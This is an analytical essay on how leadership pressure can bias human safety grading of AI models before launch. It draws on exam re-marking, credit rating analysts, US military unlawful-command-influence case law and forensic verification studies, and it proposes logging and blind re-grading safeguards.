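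A more common mistake is to overlook the rules for re-grading. During this period, schools had to re-mark maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64. Re-marking could correct an undeserved fail but not an undeserved pass, so it produced an excess of scores just above the pass mark even if every teacher was honest. Litschwartz (2018), in *Test Score Manipulation or Statistical Artifact*, simulated the effect for one algebra exam and found that it could account for 15% to 40% of the jump at the pass mark, depending on how consistently teachers marked. Her best estimate was 32%.

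That leaves most of the jump to be explained by deliberate inflation. Dee and colleagues also found somewhat more inflation in English and social studies, where the re-marking rule did not formally apply, than in maths and science. They report that inflation fell by about 80% when the state banned re-marking near misses in 2011, and disappeared when teachers from other schools took over the marking in 2012. The 2011 fall does not show how much of the inflation was innocent, because the ban removed both the statistical effect and an opportunity to inflate scores.

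An investigator also cannot tell from the excess alone what motivated the graders. Dee and colleagues found that school targets and performance pay could not explain the pattern, and concluded that many teachers probably wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. To attribute an excess to an AI developer's leadership, an investigator would need to show that the excess grew when graders learned what leadership wanted.

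A bigger weakness for safety grading is that general leniency leaves no spike. If graders add 8 points to every grade because of a launch date, the whole curve shifts but stays smooth. Dee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate captures only the extra inflation near the pass mark. The method also doesn't work on a log that contains only "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because the log doesn't record which answers were close.

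### Credit rating analysts

Credit rating agencies provide a longer record of graders who had something to gain. Their analysts assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and some later take jobs with the companies or banks whose debt they rated. Since 2010, US law has required agencies to disclose such moves and carry out look-back reviews of the ratings concerned. Researchers can therefore compare analysts' ratings with their later employers.

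*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used a difference-in-differences design to compare an agency's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Suppose an analyst's agency and a rival agency have always given a company the same rating. If the analyst's agency raises its rating one step shortly before the analyst joins that company, and the rival does not, the extra step is the estimated inflation.

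Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. They found no evidence that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other firms, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation. The ratings of future employers also became less informative, judged against market measures of the companies' credit quality. They should have become more informative if the analysts had rated these companies highly in good faith, and then wanted to work there, because they saw real strengths that others missed.

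Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, took a more favourable view of such moves. She linked 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securities built from pools of loans and issued between 2000 and 2009. According to Kempf's 2019 summary of the study, 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank, and 13% joined one whose deals they had personally rated. She measured accuracy mainly by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected an analyst's ratings.

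The banks mostly hired accurate analysts. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at one, a 78% increase. The prospect of a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. When their chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, their accuracy improved by an estimated 38% to 44%.

These results conflict less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Kempf also found that optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, although it did not improve the analyst's job prospects overall. The online magazine ProMarket reports that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities began to deteriorate during their last year at Moody's. In an earlier version of the paper, Kempf (2017) explains that studies tend to find favouritism when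 they look at people who had recently dealt with their future employer, and better performance when they look at everyone who changed jobs. Analysts in her sample were almost four times as likely to join a bank they were not rating, so most belonged only to the second group.

Cornaggia and colleagues' result is more relevant to a safety grader who hopes to be hired or promoted by the developer under test, while Kempf's is more relevant to graders who want a reputation that many employers will value. A ban on all such job moves could weaken these graders' incentive to be accurate.

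Neither design would detect a bias common to the whole industry. Kempf compared analysts with colleagues at the same agency, so the comparison would miss any leniency they all shared. Cornaggia and colleagues compared agencies with one another, which solves that problem only if the benchmark agencies were not also lenient. Missing an industry-wide bias matters because inflated ratings of securities like those in Kempf's sample contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

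Promotions are a more direct sign of what an employer wants. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who downgraded often. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. An investigator could check whether a developer promotes safety graders who fail models as readily as those who pass them, though with a dozen graders the result would mostly reflect chance.

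AI developers also lack the independent check that credit researchers get from seeing whether borrowers default or repay. Nobody may ever learn whether an answer that a grader passed would have helped someone do harm, so investigators of AI grading will have to rely more on good records of the grading itself.

### What developers would have to log

Each grade needs a record of the guideline version in force when the grader gave it. Without this record, an investigator who sees the unsafe rate fall cannot tell whether graders became more lenient or were following a more lenient guideline. Harvey and colleagues found that annotation teams often leave decisions of this kind undocumented and treat them as defaults.

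The log also has to identify the grader. Dee and colleagues had no record of which teachers had marked which exams, so they could not directly measure how lenient each teacher was. The same gap in AI grading would make it impossible to separate the effect of a launch announcement from that of one lenient grader joining the team. For an AI judge, identifying the grader means recording the model version and the full prompt.

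The log should record times precisely enough to show whether each grade came before or after an announcement. When someone changes a grade, the log should keep the original and record who changed it and why, because nobody can run a paired test on disagreements that a developer has deleted. Thomas and colleagues criticise researchers who discuss disagreements until agreement reaches a target and then report only the final score.

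The hardest item to record is what graders had been told. A developer can save the briefings, emails and meeting invitations it sent to each grader, but not a remark in a corridor or a news story about the launch. It could partly fill this gap by asking graders, after they finish a batch, what result they think management expects. Asking before the batch would make them think about those expectations while grading.

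Graders may reasonably worry that such a log would let managers find out who keeps failing models. The developer can reduce this risk by giving each grader a permanent code and leaving the list that matches codes to names with someone outside the launch team. An investigator could still follow each grader's record over time, and would need the names only to find out what a particular person had been told.

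## Legal tests for actual and apparent influence

Even with a complete grading log, someone has to decide how much evidence of influence justifies setting a grade aside, and who must supply that evidence. American military courts have worked on the same problem since the 1950s and have developed unusually detailed tests.

Military courts needed these tests because of how the armed forces organise courts-martial, their criminal trials. In the cases below, a senior commander known as the convening authority decided whether charges went to trial, chose the officers and enlisted members who would act as a jury, and reviewed any conviction. The jurors were usually the commander's own subordinates and depended on superiors for their ratings and promotions, and the convening authority had superiors too. Nearly everyone who judged a case worked for somebody who might care about the outcome, as at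 an AI developer.

Unlawful command influence is the improper use of a commander's authority, real or apparent, to affect a military case. It became a public scandal after the Second World War, during which the US armed forces held more than two million courts-martial. Some commanders had sent reprimands, known as "skin letters", to jurors they thought too lenient.

Congress responded in 1950 with the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Article 37 bars commanders from reprimanding a court over a verdict or sentence. It also bars anyone subject to the code from coercing a court or convening authority, or influencing them by unauthorised means. Congress also created a court of civilian judges to hear appeals, now called the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, partly to guard against such pressure.

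### The test for actual influence

In *United States v. Biagase* (1999), the appeals court set out what each side must prove. Keith Biagase, a Marine, had confessed to taking part in a violent robbery. His superiors circulated copies of the confession and condemned the crime in front of his unit. His lawyers argued that this would deter potential character witnesses. One young Marine testified that he had hesitated to help Biagase because doing so might make his own life harder.

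The defence must first produce some evidence of facts that, if true, would amount to unlawful influence, and explain logically how they could make the case unfair. The threshold is low, but speculation is not enough. On appeal, the defence must identify actual unfairness and show that the influence caused it.

The burden then shifts to the prosecution, which must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the alleged facts are false, that they don't amount to unlawful influence, or that the influence did not affect the verdict or sentence. The court chose this demanding standard because it treats unlawful influence as a violation of constitutional rights. Shifting the burden is also practical because the accused can rarely find out what officers said to one another.

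Biagase lost, largely because the trial judge had acted before any harm was done. The judge rebuked the superiors in open court and barred the unit's first sergeant from any say in the evaluations of people who testified. He required written reasons if a defence witness's next rating was lower than the last, and he offered to order any reluctant witness to appear. Four of Biagase's superiors then testified warmly for him, and his lawyers could not identify anyone who had refused to testify. A developer could copy this rule by requiring written reasons whenever a safety grader's own performance rating falls after the grader has failed a model.

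### The test for apparent influence

A decision can look compromised even when nobody can show that pressure changed it. The leading case on this is *United States v. Boyce* (2017). Lieutenant General Craig Franklin was the commander and convening authority of the Third Air Force. In February 2013 he overturned a lieutenant colonel's conviction for aggravated sexual assault, against his legal adviser's recommendation, and Congress and the press criticised him heavily. That September he declined to send another sexual assault case to trial.

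On 27 December the Air Force's chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, phoned Franklin to say that the new Secretary of the Air Force, Deborah Lee James, had lost confidence in him. Franklin could retire at a lower rank or wait for her to remove him. Three hours later he decided to retire.

That same day Franklin received the file on Rodney Boyce, an airman accused of rape and assault. Ten days later, while still in command, he sent the case to trial. The court-martial convicted Boyce. Franklin swore that his superiors' comments had not affected him, but he told Boyce's lawyers that it "would be foolish to say there is no appearance" of unlawful influence.

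All five appeal judges agreed there had been no actual influence. The majority noted that a convening authority needs only reasonable grounds to order a trial. Two witnesses had accused Boyce, physical evidence supported them, and every subordinate commander had recommended a trial. There was no reasonable likelihood that another general would have decided differently.

Three of the five judges nevertheless reversed the conviction. They asked whether an objective, disinterested observer who knew all the facts would have a significant doubt about the fairness of the case. As in *Biagase*, the defence has to produce some evidence of unlawful influence. If the prosecution cannot disprove that evidence, it must show beyond reasonable doubt that the observer would have no such doubt. The judges give considerable weight to a finding that the accused suffered no harm, but it is not decisive, because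 they are concerned with harm to public confidence in military justice.

The trial judge had called Franklin possibly the most "bombproof" convening authority available, since he had defied pressure before and was retiring. The majority disagreed because James could still have removed him at once, which would have brought bad publicity and hurt his prospects outside the military. Franklin also knew better than most generals the consequences unpopular decisions could have. It also did not matter that neither James nor Welsh had heard of Boyce's case, because the test depends on the effect of superiors' conduct and does not require them to have intended it.

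The majority listed simple steps that James and Welsh could have taken. They could have told Franklin to pass his pending cases to another headquarters or to leave them for his successor. Even after Franklin sent Boyce to trial, they could have withdrawn the charges and had an untainted commander make a new decision. That commander would probably have reached the same result, but without being under threat.

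The majority's reasoning leaves a gap because it considers what another general would have done, but not what Franklin would have done without the phone call. His record suggests that he was more willing than most generals to refuse a trial, so pressure may have changed his decision to the one others would have made. Re-grading has the same limitation. If a second grader also passes a response, the first grade was probably reasonable, but pressure might still have produced it.

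### When the observer has no significant doubt

Bowe Bergdahl, a US Army sergeant, walked off his post in Afghanistan in 2009, and the Taliban held him captive for five years. Donald Trump repeatedly called him a traitor during the 2016 presidential campaign and suggested that he deserved to be shot. In 2017, Bergdahl pleaded guilty to desertion and misbehaviour before the enemy. Trump, by then president, said that day that he could not comment but that people had heard his earlier remarks. Senator John McCain had said that his committee, which could block senior officers' promotions, would have to hold a hearing if Bergdahl received no punishment.

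In *United States v. Bergdahl* (2020), four of the five judges held that both men were capable of unlawful influence and that there was some evidence of it. But the court held three to two that a fully informed observer would not seriously doubt the result. Bergdahl had pleaded guilty voluntarily and turned down an offer to withdraw the plea. His lawyers had asked for the dishonourable discharge he received. The trial judge had also given him no prison time, although the president had made clear that he wanted severe punishment.

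The majority found one decision difficult. A hearing officer had recommended a lower-level court that could not have discharged Bergdahl, but after McCain's remark, General Robert Abrams, the convening authority, sent the case to a higher court with much greater powers. The majority reasoned that posts Abrams had held gave him access to information the hearing officer lacked about soldiers wounded in the search for Bergdahl. This innocent explanation is plausible, but access to the information does not prove that Abrams relied on it.

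*Boyce* and *Bergdahl* are hard to reconcile. In *Boyce*, strong evidence against the accused ruled out only actual influence, while in *Bergdahl* it also helped to rule out apparent influence. The best distinction is probably that Franklin, in *Boyce*, had just lost his career over similar decisions and then did what his superiors would have wanted, whereas Bergdahl's judge did the opposite of what the president wanted, at least in not sentencing him to prison.

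The two dissenting judges applied the same test and would have dismissed Bergdahl's case permanently. Chief Judge Scott Stucky had written in *Boyce* that the test made little sense, but he thought that if it ever applied, it applied here. Judge Sparks argued that the imaginary observer should understand how influence can corrupt a military trial, which an ordinary member of the public might not. Anyone who used this test on AI grades would also have to decide how much the observer should understand. A layperson might accept a 1.8% failure rate that an engineer would doubt after learning that it depended on six borderline verdicts.

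### The 2019 amendment

Congress has since made relief for apparent influence harder to obtain by changing Article 37. Courts may no longer overturn a verdict or sentence for a breach of the article unless the breach "materially prejudices the substantial rights of the accused". A note in the U.S. Code's *Title 10* dates the change to 20 December 2019, and slides from The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School (2020), which trains Army lawyers, reproduce the new text. The judges in *Bergdahl* applied the older text.

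On a plain reading, the amendment would leave someone in Boyce's position without a remedy under Article 37, because the judges all thought Boyce had suffered no harm. That person might still argue that the Constitution entitles him to a trial that looks fair, a right the *Boyce* majority also recognised.

The dissents in *Boyce* contain much of the case for the amendment. Judge Margaret Ryan thought the Air Force's leaders had harmed only Franklin. She noted that another article of the code already barred courts from reversing a conviction over a legal error that did not harm the accused. Stucky could not see why an observer who knew there had been no actual influence would still doubt the result. Marrazzo (2022) also opposes the doctrine, calling it "untenable" and its test "unworkable" in the subtitle of *Apparent Unlawful Command Influence*. Reversal may also require alleged victims to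 testify again at a new trial because of a flaw that probably changed nothing.

Stucky's point is hard to answer if the observer knows there was no influence, but courts seldom know that. In *Boyce* they knew that other generals would have ordered a trial, and they had Franklin's word that he had not felt pressured. An observer could accept both and still wonder whether Franklin had decided freely.

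The main argument against the amendment is that superiors have less reason to take precautions if a conviction stands unless the accused can show harm. Influence can also do damage beyond the case before the court. The *Boyce* majority worried that Franklin's treatment would make other convening authorities more cautious, and acknowledged that it could do nothing about cases that never reached the court.

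The amended article also lets a superior openly take a case, or a whole class of cases, away from a subordinate, but the superior generally may not limit the discretion of a subordinate who keeps a case. This rule would suit an AI developer. A chief executive who wants to settle a borderline safety question could make the decision and sign it instead of pressuring the person whose name will appear in the log.

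### Choosing a remedy

A court that finds influence can order a new decision, restore an earlier one, or end the case. *United States v. Barry* (2018) is the most useful of these cases on whether a second review is enough, because the same person did both reviews.

Rear Admiral Patrick Lorge had approved Keith Barry's conviction for sexual assault after being wrongly advised that he had no legal choice. An appeals court set the approval aside and sent the case back for a new decision. Lorge spent two and a half months reviewing the record and came to believe that Barry might be innocent. While he was deciding, Rear Admiral James Crawford, the Navy's second most senior lawyer, visited him. A judge who later investigated found that Crawford had told Lorge not to put a target on his back, or had left him with that impression. Crawford denied making the remark.

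Lorge approved the conviction again and added a note of his misgivings. Two years later he swore that he would not have approved it without the pressure he felt from senior leaders. The first approval resulted from a legal mistake, and repeating the decision introduced pressure as a new problem. A developer takes a similar risk if it returns a disputed grade to the same grader after management has learned how much depends on the grade.

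The appeals court found actual influence, although it did not think Crawford had acted intentionally. By three votes to two, it dismissed the case permanently. It rejected a fresh review partly because the litigation had lasted so long, and it doubted that anyone could dictate a new convening authority's decision. The dissenters agreed that the conviction could not stand, but would have ordered Lorge or his successor to disapprove it.

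In *Boyce*, by contrast, the court set the conviction aside but allowed a new trial, because barring one would have given a windfall to a man who had not been harmed. There was no evidence that Franklin had wanted to spare Boyce, so a new decision could remedy the doubt about whether the first had been Franklin's own. But Lorge had already concluded that he should not approve Barry's conviction, and a new admiral might have approved it. Similarly, if a log shows that a grader failed a response and changed the grade to a pass after a manager's visit, the developer should start by restoring the fail, because asking someone new to grade the response would give leadership another chance at a pass.

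In the civilian case *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), a federal judge had ruled in a dispute over a hospital while he was a trustee of a university that stood to gain from the outcome. He said he had forgotten about the university's interest, but the Supreme Court still allowed the losing side to reopen the case. It weighed the risk of injustice to the parties, the risk of injustice in other cases if it refused, and the risk to public confidence in the courts. The second risk is easy to overlook in grading. If a developer leaves one doubtful grade in place, other graders learn what it will tolerate.

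*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) concerned a panel on which one judge had a conflict of interest. As a district attorney, Ronald Castille had approved a request for the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Decades later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he joined a unanimous decision to reinstate the death sentence. Removing his vote would not have changed the result, but the US Supreme Court set the decision aside because nobody could tell how he had influenced his colleagues in their private discussions. The reasoning applies to graders who meet to agree on a verdict, but much less to graders who work separately, because a developer can remove one person's score and recalculate the result.

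Vance Spath, a military judge at Guantánamo Bay, applied for a job with the Justice Department while one of its lawyers was helping to prosecute a case before him. In *In re Al-Nashiri* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out every order he had issued in the case since applying, without trying to work out which ones the application had affected. A safety grader who secretly applies for a job on the launch team would create a similar problem, and the date of the application would be a natural place to start re-grading.

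Spath was also the Air Force judge who investigated the pressure on Lorge in *Barry*, where the appeals court had required someone from outside the Navy. His job application is not a good reason to doubt those findings, because it gave him no evident stake in the Navy's dispute. But a reviewer who is independent in one case may have a conflict in the next, so a developer has to check for conflicts each time.

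### The tests applied to a set of safety grades

In the earlier example, a safety test has 18 clear failures and six borderline responses, and more than 20 failures block the release. On Monday an executive tells the whole company that the model will launch in May. On Wednesday a safety grader passes all six borderline responses, which clears the model for release. A colleague objects, and a reviewer applies the courts' tests.

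The reviewer first needs some evidence of undue influence, and the announcement alone is probably not enough. In *Barry*, the Navy's most senior lawyer had also talked to Lorge about political pressure over sexual assault cases. The court held that this was not unlawful influence, because the conversation was general and took place well before Barry's case reached Lorge. But if the executive also told the grader on Tuesday that she hoped a few half-refusals would not hold things up, that remark would count as evidence, even if she meant it as small talk. It concerned these particular grades and came while the grader was still deciding, much like Crawford's warning.

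The developer must then disprove the influence. It could show that the conversation never happened, or that the executive was only repeating a written rule that half-refusals pass. Otherwise, it must show that her remark did not affect the verdicts. The grader's assurance would carry limited weight, as Franklin's did, and six verdicts are too few for the statistical tests that work on larger logs.

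The developer could have the six responses graded again by people who know nothing about the launch or the first grades. If the new graders also pass all six, the case resembles *Boyce*, and the reviewer would probably find no actual influence. If they fail three, the total rises to 21 and the model may not be released. The reviewer would then find actual influence, because the developer has the burden of proof and could no longer show that the remark was harmless. The new grades would not prove that the remark changed the first ones, since two careful graders can disagree about borderline responses.

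If the new graders pass all six, the reviewer turns to apparent influence. A fully informed observer would know about the remark, any bonus that depended on the launch, and the second set of grades. If the new graders also report to the executive, the observer could still reasonably have doubts. If they work for someone else and graded blind, the developer has done what the *Boyce* majority faulted the Air Force for not doing, and the observer has little reason for doubt.

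If the first grader had instead failed all six responses despite the executive's remark, the result would resemble the sentence in *Bergdahl*, which also went against real pressure. An observer would have no reason to suspect the grader of leniency.

### A grade is not a verdict

A court-martial decides what happens to a person with rights, whereas a safety grade is evidence about a model. This difference matters most for the remedy. When a court dismisses a tainted case, the accused goes free and the government loses its case because of its own misconduct. A model has no right to be released, and releasing it because its safety test was tainted would reward the developer for the taint. A developer should treat a tainted pass as a missing result and delay the release until it has a sound one.

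The argument for requiring material prejudice is also weaker for grading than for trials. The dissenters in *Boyce* objected to overturning a conviction that was very probably correct, and a new trial is slow, expensive and hard on witnesses. Grading six responses again might take an afternoon. Apparent influence can therefore be enough reason to re-grade, although it is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

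Proof beyond reasonable doubt is probably too strict a standard for grades. Courts use it because wrongly punishing someone is a serious harm. In safety grading, wrongly passing a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a safe one, which is a reason to make the developer defend its passes. But careful people may always disagree about a borderline response, so a developer that had to remove every reasonable doubt might never be able to rely on a pass.

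Courts can also uncover facts that most reviewers of AI grades cannot. In *Barry*, the appeals court could order an outside judge to take sworn evidence from admirals, and it published his findings. A developer's internal reviewer may report to the executive whose remark is in question. The fully informed observer is also harder to imagine in AI grading, because people outside the company will rarely learn that there were six borderline responses, let alone who spoke to the grader on Tuesday.

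## What re-grading removes and what it leaves

Re-grading is a cheap response to suspect safety grades, and it resembles the fresh decision that courts often order. Its effect depends mostly on who re-grades, what they know, and which items they receive.

### Four people who could grade again

Suppose a developer's graders score responses for safety on a seven-point scale. Everyone in the office knows the launch date, and knowing it raises every grade by half a point. Each grader also makes individual errors of about one point. The developer doubts one of the grades and could ask any of four people to grade that response again.

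A second look by the original grader would catch slips, such as a misread line, but the grader still knows the launch date and is still as strict or lenient by temperament. A colleague who sees the first grade has a different temperament but will probably lean towards that grade. A colleague who does not see it will form a separate opinion, though with the same launch date in mind. Blind re-grading uses an outsider who knows neither the first grade nor what leadership wants.

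The grade equation, in which a grade is true quality plus shared bias plus individual error, gives the typical error of a single grade:

typical error = √(shared bias² + individual error²) = √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12

The table shows what remains when the developer averages the old and new grades. It assumes that half the variance in individual error comes from each grader's lasting severity, and that a colleague who sees the first grade gives it 60% of the weight.

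| Who grades again | Shared bias left in the average | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| The original grader | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A colleague who sees the first grade | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| A colleague who does not see it | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| An outsider blind to the grade and the priority | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Re-grading by the three insiders leaves the full half-point of bias. It reduces the typical error only because the graders' individual errors partly average out, so the grades become more consistent but no less lenient.

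Averaging in an outsider's grade removes only half the bias, because the average still includes the biased grade. Discarding the first grade would remove all of it, but for any one response, a single outsider's grade is less accurate than the average, with a typical error of 1.00. For a whole test, discarding the first grades is usually better. If several outsiders share the work, their individual errors largely cancel over hundreds of responses, whereas averaging would leave a quarter-point bias in every grade.

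### More colleagues or a few outsiders

With n graders who work separately, the typical error of their average is

√(shared bias² + individual error² / n)

Nine colleagues reduce the typical error from about 1.12 to 0.60, but no number of colleagues can reduce it below 0.5, the size of their shared bias. Four unbiased outsiders are enough to reduce it to 0.5, and nine reduce it to 0.33.

The formula also implies that the first extra colleague helps most, reducing the typical error by 0.25, while the second reduces it by only 0.10. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes a 1971 experiment with biology essays that found the same pattern. A second examiner improved reliability more than a third or fourth did.

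More recent studies found smaller gains. One, which used more than 500,000 marks from live exams, found that a second marker improved reliability only slightly. Ofqual suggests that changes in the exams may explain this, and concludes that better questions and mark schemes would achieve more than extra markers. A developer whose graders often disagree might likewise gain more from rewriting its safety standard than from paying for more grades.

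Most of these studies measured success by how well examiners agreed with one another or with a senior examiner, so they could not have detected a bias that all the examiners shared. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) describes a 1960s dispute that raised this issue. A critic named Cox complained that averaging several markers' scores was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner, a statistician, replied that this was true only if markers were consistent with themselves but disagreed strongly with one another. If they broadly agreed, Pilliner argued, the average validly expressed the team's consensus.

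Pilliner was right about reliability, but his proof offers no protection against a consensus that is half a point too high.

The best field evidence that outside markers remove a shared bias comes from New York's Regents exams, where score inflation disappeared once teachers from other schools marked the exams. That reform changed who marked the exams the first time, so it did not test re-marking itself.

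Outsiders also differ in how strictly they grade. In *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, examiners who all marked the same 100 scripts gave considerably different average marks. If one strict outsider re-grades an entire safety test, every grade falls, and an investigator could mistake the outsider's severity for proof that the original graders were lenient. Dividing the responses randomly among several outsiders would largely prevent this.

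Training might not make outside graders equally strict. A 2005 review by Meadows and Billington describes a study in which judges mostly kept their own level of severity over ten years, despite retraining before each session. Other studies in the review found that severity drifted within days or weeks, so the developer would also need to mix in some items with known grades to check how strict each outside grader is at the time.

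### Asking the same person

Asking the original grader to re-grade is the cheapest option, and it seems fair to the grader. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested how well experts repeat their own judgements when the circumstances change. They recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each, they found an archived pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real criminal case in 2000.

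The examiners had agreed to be tested within the next year but did not know when. A colleague handed each of them a pair of prints from that examiner's own past work and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners could take as long as they liked and had instructions to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

Only one of the five called the prints a match again. Three called them a definite non-match, and one thought there was too little information to decide.

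The experiment tested only five examiners, and the story they were given was a very strong hint. It also had no comparison group of examiners who judged their old prints again without a story, and some inconsistency is normal. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who judged the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of five examiners would change their minds by chance in about one of every 2,000 such experiments. The story therefore very probably mattered, but five people are too few to establish how often such a story would change an examiner's conclusion.

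Dror and colleagues also sent the five pairs, without the story, to two other experienced examiners, who both independently called every pair a match. This is a useful check on whether the prints were too poor to judge, but an examiner who receives a pair for verification may assume that someone has already matched it.

The experiment suggests that graders' current beliefs influence how they re-grade an item. If the launch date is unchanged, the original grader is likely to repeat the biased grade. If an investigator explains that the first passes looked too lenient, the grader may overcorrect, and the new failures would then be poor evidence that the original passes were wrong. Outside graders may also overcorrect if they are told this. An investigator can reduce the risk by mixing the doubtful responses with ordinary ones and giving no reason for the work.

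In earlier laboratory tests by the same group, emotional context influenced students' judgements of ambiguous prints but had minimal effect on clear ones. Overcorrection is therefore also likely to be worst on borderline responses, the ones most worth re-grading.

A developer using an AI judge can delete any mention of the launch from the prompt and run the judge again. This would remove bias caused by the deleted text, but not leniency the judge learned in training.

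### When the second grader sees the first grade

Suppose the developer finds an unbiased outsider but sends the first grade along with the response, and the outsider gives 60% weight to that grade and 40% to their own reading. If the first grade was half a point too high, the new one will be too high by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. The gap between the two grades will also be only 40% of what it would have been if the outsider had graded independently, so the check will look more reassuring than it should.

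An exam study gives an idea of how much weight people put on an earlier mark. For *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007), Carmen Vidal Rodeiro had examiners re-mark 200 English and 200 Classical Greek scripts from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. In each subject, two senior examiners each marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments removed and 100 with them visible, so that every script was re-marked in both forms.

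| Senior examiners' re-marks | Original marks removed | Original marks visible |
|---|---|---|
| Greek: identical to the original mark | 17% | 50% |
| Greek: average difference from the original, out of 60 | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| English: identical to the original mark | 3% | 36% |
| English: average difference from the original, out of 40 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| English: average mark (22.08 originally) | 25.31 | 22.73 |

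In both subjects, the differences were about a third as large when examiners could see the original marks. Examiners would produce this result if they gave about two-thirds of the weight to the original mark and a third to their own judgement.

The averages in English are more relevant to shared bias. The two senior examiners were about 3.2 marks more generous than the original examiners when they could not see the original marks. The gap fell to about 0.65 marks when they could see them, so about four-fifths of the difference in standards disappeared. If outside graders followed the first grade that closely, re-grading would reduce a half-point bias in safety grades by only a tenth of a point.

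The senior examiners may have been right to follow the old marks. Vidal Rodeiro points out that the original examiner's comments may show a second examiner something they would have missed. The original examiners had also attended a full meeting to agree on standards before they marked, while the re-markers had only a shorter one, so the original marks may have been better. But the second marker adopts the first marker's standard whether or not it was right.

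Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the first marks, but blind re-marking created extra work afterwards. A principal examiner had to settle any difference of more than 10% of the available marks. This happened with 45% of the blind English re-marks (including those by less senior examiners), compared with 11.5% of those with visible marks. Showing people the first grade is therefore an easy way to avoid disagreements, and a manager under pressure to launch would have an obvious reason to prefer it.

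Murphy (1979) had already reported this finding in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*. Two senior examiners re-marked the same 200 scripts, half with the original marks and comments and half without. Removing the marks and comments considerably changed how closely the examiners agreed with the original marks and with each other.

Forensic scientists show the same tendency in real cases. In *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) studied laboratory examiners who check each other's conclusions about whether a particular gun fired a bullet. Checkers who did not know the first examiner's conclusion disagreed with it about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of comparisons, while those who knew it disagreed in 12.5%, again a little under a third as often.

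The 42.3% suggests that most disagreements never surface when the checker knows the first conclusion. It is not an error rate, because nobody knows the right answer in real casework and two examiners may differ by only one step on a scale. A developer that reported a 12.5% disagreement rate between its graders and its reviewers would make the grades seem much more settled than they were.

When re-grading reveals a disagreement, someone still has to resolve it. Mattijssen and colleagues found that the odds of an examiner's conclusion becoming the final one were about 2.5 times higher if the examiner had higher status. If a junior examiner's view prevailed half the time, a senior's would prevail about 71% of the time. Higher-status examiners may also be better examiners. But if the senior person on a safety team is also the one closest to the launch, discussion can reintroduce the bias that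 blind re-grading removed. Google's raters said something similar happened in their consensus meetings.

The FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, is the best-known case in which checkers who knew the first answer failed to catch an error. In 2004 an FBI examiner matched his fingerprint to one from a bag of detonators found near the Madrid bombings. Several other experts, including one from outside the FBI, confirmed the match knowing that the FBI had already made it. The FBI arrested Mayfield, and the error came to light only after Spanish police matched the print to another man.

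The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's experts had overlooked "important differences" between the prints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006). The inspector general's full report, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), also covers an expert panel's review of the error. The panel listed among the main causes a failure to properly follow the four steps of fingerprint examination: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification.

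Verification corresponds to re-grading. In Mayfield's case, several experts verified a wrong answer, which made it look much stronger. The outside expert was independent of the FBI, but this helped little because that expert also started from the FBI's conclusion. One case cannot show how often this happens. The two prints were also unusually similar, so a blind check might have failed too.

Scientific American reported a similar error in a Rhode Island firearms case. Examiners decided that two cartridge cases came from the same gun because a few marks lined up, although one had rounded corners where the other had square ones. Colleagues who knew the first conclusion did not correct it, and an outside expert later found the error.

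### Re-grading only the unwelcome grades

A developer can bias its results without biasing a single grader, simply by choosing which grades to check. Suppose a neutral grader would pass a certain borderline response 30% of the time. The developer re-grades every response marked "unsafe", accepts every response marked "safe", and lets the second grade stand. The chance that the response passes is

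0.3 + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.51

The response now passes more often than not, even though every grader was fair and blind. A third attempt would raise its chance of passing to about 66%.

In the earlier example, a launch depends on six borderline responses, each with even odds of failing. Grading each response once gives a 66% chance of a delay. If the developer re-grades each failure once and keeps the new grade, the chance falls to 17%. Influence as strong as the largest gap between the opposing forensic experts reduced the chance only from 66% to 32%.

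This can happen without anyone intending it. Somebody will naturally ask for a failure to be checked because it blocks the launch, but a pass seldom attracts attention. New York's schools had a similar rule for re-checking exams that fell just short of the pass mark, and that rule by itself produced part of the jump in scores there.

An investigator who suspects leniency is likely to make the opposite mistake and re-grade only the passes. A response with a 30% chance of passing each grading would then pass both only 9% of the time. The developer may accept this extra strictness as a precaution, but it should do so openly, because it amounts to changing the standard.

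Reversals are also easy to misread as evidence of influence. If graders pass 100 such responses and blind outsiders re-grade them, the outsiders will fail about 70, even if nobody influenced the first graders. To learn about influence, the investigator has to re-grade a random sample of passes and failures together, or compare the reversal rate with that of similar responses from a month with less pressure.

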